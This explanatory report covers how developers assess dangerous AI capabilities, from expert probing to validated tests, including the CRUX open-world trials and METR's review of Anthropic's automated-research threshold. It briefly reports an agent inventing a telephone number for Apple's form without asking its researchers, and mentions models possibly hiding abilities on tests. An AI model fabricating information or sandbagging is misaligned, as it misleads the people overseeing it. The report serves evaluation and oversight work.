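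The weakness of a fixed statistical standard is that it requires the same strength of evidence whether the possible loss is a few stolen bank balances or an epidemic. The cost rule lowers the cutoff as the possible loss grows, so for the most severe harms it favors acting before there is proof. But the rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough loss, or avoid one by assuming that safeguards are expensive.

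Companies have similar freedom in choosing what to compare a model with. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 helps estimate how much harm Reflection could prevent, since attackers could use Kimi K3 instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, each would use earlier releases to excuse its own, and dangerous ability could spread without any single release appearing to add much. Anthropic avoided this in its 2025 tests by comparing models with what people could do using tools from 2023. That comparison measures the total change better, but it can exaggerate how much harm one company's safeguards would prevent.

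Outsiders can limit this freedom only if they can check the evidence. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI questioned whether companies' tests measure the real risk that amateurs will develop biological weapons. A critic's review, *ChatGPT Agent*, called OpenAI's security standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. The concern also applies when a company decides that a model is safe. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold and noted that important parts of the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

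Companies can act early and still be accountable if they publish their cutoff, comparison and estimate of the loss before testing, and set a date to review any restriction. The estimate would still be a judgment, but a company could no longer quietly change it after seeing the result.

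## Moving from judgment to tests

When a capability is new, assessors may have little to rely on except expert judgment. As they learn which tasks matter and how models approach them, they can replace parts of that judgment with tests, usually in stages. If a test becomes too easy, they have to return to judgment.

### When to build a test

Before paying for a test, a developer should check that the threat model is stable, that the result could change a decision and that testers can run the task safely. In the fraud example, if the developer's experts still disagree about whether the model would collect money by bank transfer or gift card, a test of bank transfers may measure the wrong step. If the developer would add the same safeguards whatever the score, it should spend the money on the safeguards. Testers can run simulated calls to consenting volunteers safely enough, but not calls to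 unsuspecting strangers. If no safe task resembles the dangerous one, experts have to keep judging that step themselves.

The stages below combine practices that researchers and developers describe separately.

| Stage | Move on when | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists probe the model | They agree which steps matter and can define success in advance | Whether an alarming answer would help a real attacker |
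| One or a few realistic trials | Testers can tell the model's own failures from accidents of the set-up | Whether human help changed the result |
| Pilot task set | Graders agree on the scores, and testers have removed the shortcuts they found | Whether the tasks still represent the threat |
| Validation | Scores predict the results of more realistic trials for several models | Whether those trials resemble a real attack |
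| Routine use | The test saturates or the threat changes, which sends assessors back to an earlier stage | Where to set the alarm level and what to do when a model reaches it |

### Probing by specialists

In the first stage, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or have it carry out parts of the attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk this way does not show that the risk is low. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they attempt and which tools the model has.

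A written protocol can record all of these so another team can repeat the exercise. It should also include a comparison with what people can do without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team reports rarely have one, and that the exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. The fraud developer could have investigators write telephone scripts using only the internet, then write more with the model's help. Volunteers would hear both sets without knowing which is which.

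Some developers also write down their scoring criteria and planned analysis before testing, which makes it harder to change them afterwards to suit the results. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that this may sometimes be undesirable because testers often find flaws in their design only during the evaluation. A developer can handle this by keeping the original plan and recording each change with its date and reason.

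### An agent publishes an iPhone app

After probing, testers can give the model one long, realistic task and closely study what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They also introduce CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run such evaluations regularly.

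In the first CRUX trial, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they were more interested in whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy, including security certificates, a privacy policy, and Apple's questionnaires and review. An agent that could do this might let spammers flood the store with apps.

The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. It had a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer program. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation, partly because capable models can often guess that they are being tested. The researchers first did two dry runs that ended before anything was submitted to Apple. Setting up the environment took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in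 model fees.

In the real trial, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash. Only one was avoidable. The agent could not find login details it had received earlier, but after a reminder it found a stored key and carried on.

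The trial cost about $1,000, but developing and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without prompting, it handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer would therefore pay far less than $1,000 for each additional app.

The agent succeeded, but its logs, which record its actions and reasoning, show that it invented a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store listing had a badly formatted screenshot, so approval is weak evidence of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, the trial did not test whether the agent could recover from a rejection.

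### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | iPhone app trial |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Uses live people, services or platforms | The real App Store |
| Complexity and duration | Would take a person days or weeks, with many connected steps | A process that often takes several days |
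| Number of tasks | One or a few | One |
| Human intervention | People may help with incidental obstacles | Five interventions |
| Method of evaluation | Mainly close reading of logs | Logs, plus whether Apple published the app |

An evaluation does not have to fit all five. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents build a compiler at a cost of about $20,000. The agents worked in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was a single long task that people assessed by examining the work in detail.

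The researchers found that almost every earlier trial lacked at least one basic element, such as public logs or a clear statement of what it measured. They make six recommendations:

1. **Define the capability.** State what the trial measures and what a success would show. Observers disagreed about the compiler partly because it was impressive for an AI agent but poor by professional standards.
2. **Document interventions.** Help the agent past incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how.
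3. **Analyze and publish the logs.** Outsiders can then check the conclusions, even if they cannot reproduce the run.
4. **Monitor the run as it happens.** A second agent could flag problems such as the invented telephone number before they cause harm.
5. **Hold dry runs.** These expose faults in the set-up that would otherwise spoil the result.
6. **Report the cost.** Readers can then judge whether a larger budget might have produced a better result.

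Open-world trials have seven acknowledged limits. They are hard to reproduce or standardize. They cannot reliably rank models, because one model's results may vary more between runs than two models' results differ. A best-case success does not show how the agent would do on a typical attempt. Judging the work takes a lot of experts' time. Even careful readers can miss something in logs that may run to hundreds of millions of words or word fragments. Human help can make it unclear how much the agent achieved alone. The internet changes, so an agent that repeats the task a year later might find a published solution.

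These limits matter less for an early warning than for a decision that a model is safe. If the fraud model deceives one volunteer after a tester has fixed a broken telephone connection, the result is still an important warning, because a criminal could have fixed the connection too. If the model fails, the developer needs to know whether it would also have failed with better tools, more attempts or a different victim before deciding that it is safe.

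A later CRUX trial had no outside reviewer like Apple to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 each in model fees, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering but chose weak data and gave up too early on promising ideas. A repeat of one project with a different model and different software had similar problems.

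The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. The agents' papers were weak enough that any harshness probably didn't change the verdict, but it could in a closer case. For a dangerous capability, the developer could have specialists grade a mixture of human and AI work without telling them which is which.

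### What a handful of runs can show

The iPhone trial showed that an agent could publish an app, but one success is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. An agent with a success rate of only 5 percent would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so at 95 percent confidence the trial rules out only rates below about 5 percent.

A run of failures also leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose the fraud model fails in all of 20 independent simulated frauds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce 20 failures 5 percent of the time:

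(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14 percent, just below the 15 percent the developer considers dangerous but above the 10 percent at which it wants a warning. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, here 15 percent.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|
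| 5 | 45% | $5,000 |
| 20 | 14% | $20,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $300,000 |

Perfect scores have the same weakness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published research from its code and data. Two agents solved all 19 tasks in one set, but the 95 percent interval for their true success rate ran from 83.2 to 100 percent.

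The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent, but runs of the same model often share a fault. If the simulated bank rejects every transfer because of a programming error, testers learn no more about the model from 20 failures than from one. Testers should vary the victims, prompts and tools, and read the logs of failed runs before counting them.

How much reliability matters depends on the threat. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95^20). A criminal who can make thousands of cheap calls would find that rate useful, while an attacker whose first failure alerts the police might not. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the chance of success over many tries, or the success rate for a given budget, alongside the best result.

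### Building a pilot task set

If realistic trials show what separates success from failure, testers can turn them into a set of shorter tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In the essay *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor and colleagues suggest using such trials to find tasks that agents still can't do, as a first step toward new benchmarks. The developer testing for fraud might find that its model persuades trusting volunteers but fails with those who ask to call back. It could then write 40 simulated calls in which the volunteer becomes suspicious at different points.

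Many pilot tasks will turn out to be faulty. Nadgir and colleagues examined CORE-Bench Hard, an established set of 45 research-reproduction tasks, and found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. Some of the answer keys were wrong, and in some tasks an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. These flaws were hard to find earlier because weaker agents failed before reaching them. To build a separate set, the researchers started with 30 candidate tasks, added six, and then discarded 17, leaving 19.

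The software around a model can also affect its score more than the model does. On a corrected 39-task version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent with one set of agent software and 51.3 percent with another. A developer that piloted its test with only the weaker software could have set the alarm level far too low for the same model with the stronger software.

Testers can't substitute asking the model how it did for checking the results. When Nadgir and colleagues had agents state their confidence after each task, the average was 32.1 percent, although the agents had succeeded 93 percent of the time. Their stated confidence was no better than random guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

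### Validating the scores

The developer can begin validation by having people attempt the pilot tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers compare novices using the model with experts, and if the novices still do much worse on a key task, they treat the gap as evidence that the task remains an obstacle. This assumes that a novice needs nearly expert ability to cause serious harm, which may be true of making a virus but not of telephone fraud, where an average caller can make money.

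The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggested that even a model that matches experts on a test may not help people much in practice. For research reproduction, though, high benchmark scores did go with practical benefit. In a small randomized experiment using 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the solo attempts were unfinished at the three-hour limit.

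Validation also requires both strong and weak examples. In the research trial by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer with access only to the finished paper accepted none of the agents' drafts. The human experts also rejected the final papers, but this agreement doesn't show that the AI reviewer could recognize a good paper, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Before using the test to judge a model, the developer of the fraud test should check that it gives high scores to skilled human callers and low scores to clumsy ones.

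The test is ready for routine use once its scores predict the results of more realistic trials for several models, including some that its developer did not use to design it. With only two models, almost any test has an even chance of ranking them correctly. Adding models need not be very expensive, because most of the cost of a human trial is fixed. According to METR's essay on the laboratory trial, adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants.

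### Routine use with an alarm level

The developer can now run the test on every new model. Its 10 percent warning level refers to success in real frauds, so the developer must use the validation trials to find the corresponding test score. If models that passed 24 of the 40 simulated calls succeeded in about 10 percent of the more realistic trials, the warning level on the test is 24 passes, or lower to allow for chance.

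The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence for routine assessments that begins with the tests that need the fewest resources. Developers can usually compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. If the model comes close to a threshold, they test it for the specific abilities whose absence currently limits attackers, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If it passes those tests, they may simulate a large part of the attack.

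Many developers also decide in advance that a certain rise in scores, or a certain amount of time, will trigger deeper testing even if the model seems far from a threshold. This helps catch abilities that the benchmarks measure poorly. The Forum reports that developers may deliberately test too many models in depth, since missing a dangerous one is worse than running an unnecessary test.

Testing still requires judgment when a model does something new. If the next fraud model can control a web browser, its score on telephone calls may stay the same while its chance of moving the money rises. Experts have to notice that the test no longer covers the threat.

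### When a test can overrule the experts

If experts said a model could not do a task, a single success in a realistic test can be enough to show that they were wrong. For example, they were wrong if the fraud model completes a simulated fraud with no more human help than a criminal could get. They may still be right that the model would rarely succeed or that real banks would stop it.

A model's failure on a test should overrule experts only if four conditions hold. The test must have predicted how models of similar ability performed in more realistic tests. Testers must have ruled out faults in the set-up and made a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. The tasks must cover the routes that the experts consider dangerous. And the sample must be large enough for the result to contradict the experts' estimate.

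The earlier breakdown of the fraud put the success rate at about 11 percent. If that is correct, the model would fail 20 times in a row about 10 percent of the time (0.89^20), so 20 failures are weak evidence against the estimate. It would fail 50 times in a row only about 0.3 percent of the time, so if the other conditions hold, 50 failures should persuade the developer that the estimate was too high for the simulated attack.

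When the experts disagree with a test result, the developer should ask them which condition the test doesn't meet, and then check. If they say the simulated victims were too suspicious, the developer can repeat the calls with more trusting ones. An objection that no experiment could address is a poor reason to ignore a test whose past predictions were accurate. The developer should still defer to the experts on steps that the test leaves out, such as whether a criminal could open enough bank accounts.

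### Recording predictions first

Experts should write down their predictions before they see any results. Otherwise they may remember having expected whatever happened, and nobody can tell whether a test has taught them anything. Written predictions also show in advance which result would be surprising.

Before the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that the agents' work would earn at least a weak acceptance and a 60 percent chance that it would include something of interest to the original authors. The work did not earn an acceptance, but it included some minor findings that interested them. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. However, the group underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Nine of the eleven who answered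 a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of them, but the agents resolved every technical problem except one bug in the OpenClaw software.

A simple way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The scores for the median forecasts are (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which average 0.125. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Two questions are far too few to show skill, but a developer that records predictions for every trial will gradually learn whose judgment to trust on which subjects.

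The developer can score the test in the same way by using it to predict the result of a more realistic trial. Suppose the experts expect 40 percent of volunteers to pay in live simulated calls, while the pilot scores imply 25 percent. If 20 percent pay, the squared errors are 0.04 for the experts and 0.0025 for the test. Several results like this would justify giving the test more weight. If the experts' predictions were consistently more accurate, the developer should improve the test before relying on it.

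Experts can also record how they would respond to each possible result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which half of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. In that case, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if only 5 percent of novices succeeded. The forecasters expected a success rate of 7 percent if the trial took place in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. A future trial could test their forecast of AI's progress, and anyone could then check whether they changed their risk estimates as they had said they would.

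Recorded predictions also make researchers' biases easier to spot. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, a doubt that could have affected how they designed the trial and interpreted its failures. They published the survey responses, the reviews and many of the logs so that people with other views could check their interpretation.

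### Cost and short useful lives

Long, realistic tasks are expensive to validate because people have to complete them too. Suppose a developer writes 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and wants two people to attempt each one:

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

At $300 an hour, 3,200 hours of specialist time would cost $960,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Failed attempts would raise the total. Ten specialists each working 20 hours a week would need 16 weeks.

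Models may outgrow the test within that time. METR expanded the set of tasks behind its time-horizon measure in January 2026 and reported the following month that the new set was already nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Measuring stronger models would require still longer tasks.

Replacing a test can also make it harder to compare new models with older ones. METR (2026) recalculated time horizons on the expanded set for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their software, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Developers can limit this problem by running both the old and new tests while they still have access to several earlier models.

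A test's useful life matters as much as its initial price. METR's essay estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $400,000, much less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial. But a developer that had to replace a test at that price every three months would spend $1.6 million a year. For a fast-moving capability, a few realistic trials and a panel of experts may be better value than a large benchmark. A benchmark makes more sense when the developer expects to run it on many models before they master it.

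### Returning to judgment

When a test saturates, the developer should first check whether the high scores are genuine. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected the errors and shortcuts they had found in CORE-Bench Hard, the best agent scored 100 percent and the next four 97.4 percent, so faults in the benchmark did not explain the saturation. They could still use the benchmark to compare the agents' cost, consistency and software. For a dangerous capability, such comparisons can show that an attack is becoming cheaper or more reliable after the score has stopped rising.

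However, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the danger, so it has to ask specialists again what a real attacker must do that the test leaves out. If the fraud model passes all 40 simulated calls, investigators might want to know whether it can keep up a deception for several weeks or avoid a bank's fraud checks. The developer can study this in a new realistic trial and use the results to design harder tasks.

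After the first assessment, the experts can study the logs of earlier models, and the developer can give more weight to the experts whose recorded predictions were accurate. The developer can also keep running the old test to catch faults. If a new model fails parts of it that its predecessor passed easily, the set-up may be broken or the model may be hiding its ability.

The developer should start building a replacement test before models reach the ceiling of the current one. If scores rise by 5 percentage points a month and a replacement takes four months to build, the developer should start when the best model reaches 80 percent. If it waits until models score 100 percent, it will have no useful test for at least four months and will have to rely on expert judgment for every model it finishes in that time.

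## How Anthropic judged its research threshold after its tests saturated

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its tests for this had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Over the next nine months, Anthropic and METR moved from asking staff about a model to measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. By November Anthropic was warning investors that it might be about to cross its research threshold.

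### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic gives three reasons to worry about automated research. A government whose research suddenly sped up could gain a lasting military advantage. Models with dangerous goals could use the technology they were developing against people. AI that improves AI could also bring on many other risks before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in the other threats it assesses, which include biological weapons. By the cost rule, stakes that large justify precautions even if the probability is small.

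In February the company described the danger as AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model could therefore cross the line by replacing researchers or by making them much faster. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July puts a number on the acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it sets two conditions:

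1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Most capability thresholds describe what one model can do, but this one describes how fast a company is progressing, so no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. The words "or expects" also make it partly a forecast. Suppose Anthropic measured a pace of 1.6 times the old rate and expected 2.1 times within six months because of a model still in training. Anthropic would already have met the first condition, even though none of its existing models had doubled the pace.

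### February: a survey in place of tests

Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher or engineer. If the model could not do a junior employee's job, it could hardly automate a whole research team.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software repairs from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tasks in improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near saturation on most tasks |
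| Internal set of scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613, when only a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody said the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The research projects were the closest to real work, but the model had just passed the level above which their results were no longer reassuring. The person who designed the test had set that level by judgment. Anthropic therefore based its argument mostly on the survey.

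Anthropic asked people from research, infrastructure and maintenance whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model. They said the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, which is a doubling.

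Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to show with concrete tests.

### METR's objections

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summarized its follow-up conversations with staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1 percent. If all 16 employees had put it at 30 percent, which nobody would call very low, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". No set of answers to the survey could therefore have supported Anthropic's conclusion by itself.

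Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not check the other 11 answers in this way, so it could find false alarms but not misses, such as an "unlikely" from someone who had misread the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries.

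One of the five did not answer the question directly. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and still reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one non-answer. METR also wrote an updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report.

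The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included the name of the safety level in question, staff read in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem. It was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as its trial with software developers had shown, and that they would be even worse at guessing what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

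The argument had two further gaps that better answers would not have closed. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without doing that. METR gave the example of models that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people choose the overall direction. Such models might still fail a test of whether they could replace a researcher.

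The other gap was Anthropic's assumption that a model unable to automate AI research could not yet automate dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing how close models were to human experts in each field. Models might automate AI research first because AI companies train them heavily on programming. But biology has different bottlenecks, and GPT-5 had already greatly improved one laboratory procedure. If models automated biology research first, a test based on AI research would give no warning.

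METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably correct, but much of this evidence appeared only after the model's release, and the evidence Anthropic published in February was not enough to justify the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the text.

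### April to August: from replacement to speed

Acceleration became the more pressing question with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. It then rose by 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the trend changed with the release of Opus 4.5, or by 67.4 points a year (more than four times as fast) if it changed with Opus 4.6. The larger figure depended almost entirely on one jump between two models, so it was weak evidence of a lasting trend. Anthropic attributed the improvement to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models then available. If that was right, the jump did not count toward a threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

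Staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity were also rising. Anthropic reported that employees thought they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee could do four hours of work in one, including thinking, writing and attending meetings. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

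Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before. The company added that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Even if all the code were equally useful, the gain would be smaller than eightfold. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day on code and AI makes that half eight times faster. A job that took one day now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 days, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall.

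In August Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. Anthropic set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress and said it had not reached that point, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster.

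METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

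The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for such data to detect. If the standard error were 0.3 (an invented but fairly modest figure), the probability that the true value was above 2 would be 46 percent. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that probability somewhat. Even so, readers of the public version would have mistaken a nearly even chance that the value was above 2 for a negative finding.

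METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Both can be true because a company can improve its models twice as fast as before even if those models still can't cause a catastrophe.

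Outside checks on individual models were much more limited. When METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tasks of its own, including an open-ended research project and a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR called the assessment preliminary.

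### November: eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied training data, staffing, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. Anthropic gave METR free access to its released models for the work but did not pay it.

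Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear goals and gradable results. It is much less certain that open-ended work has sped up as much.

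Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis found the same weakness in such indices, which rank models better than they measure the distances between them.

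Including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The threshold requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier pace, which gives a smaller ratio than a comparison with its relatively slow period before late 2025.

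The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise unchanged. Later internal models, however, continued the steeper trend. METR dated each one by when most employees could use it. Adding the newest models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards. Some outsiders had expected much less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites as having predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

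METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The employees it interviewed disagreed about the causes. One said researchers used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now ran far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

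Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

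### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Early that same week, Anthropic had been more cautious in its filing for a public share offering, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. The central estimate is 2, but the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence fits either view. The answer also depends on how one counts AI's share. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which falls just short if AI must account for the whole doubling. But the policy, as Cotra summarizes it, requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI, and 80 percent seems enough for that.

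The threshold counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company can consistently hold that no existing model has met it and that future models will. But if Anthropic firmly expected such a model soon, it would already have met the threshold. Anthropic avoids this in the filing by using the word "may", which leaves open how probable a doubling must be before the company counts it as expected. A company that requires a 50 percent probability will act much earlier than one that requires 90 percent.

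METR's other findings make a further speed-up fairly likely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

### How staff estimates relate to the company's pace

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company.

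Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each accounted for half of the earlier progress and the growth of computing power stayed the same, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Tripling the rate therefore requires people to work nine times as fast:

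pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(speed-up of researchers)

The formula can be applied to each of the staff estimates.

| Model in use | Speed-up reported by staff | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Best internal model in October | 12 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra's own range is four to nine times, because she allows for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving ones that take more work. That correction would slightly lower the last figure in the table and bring it closer to METR's.

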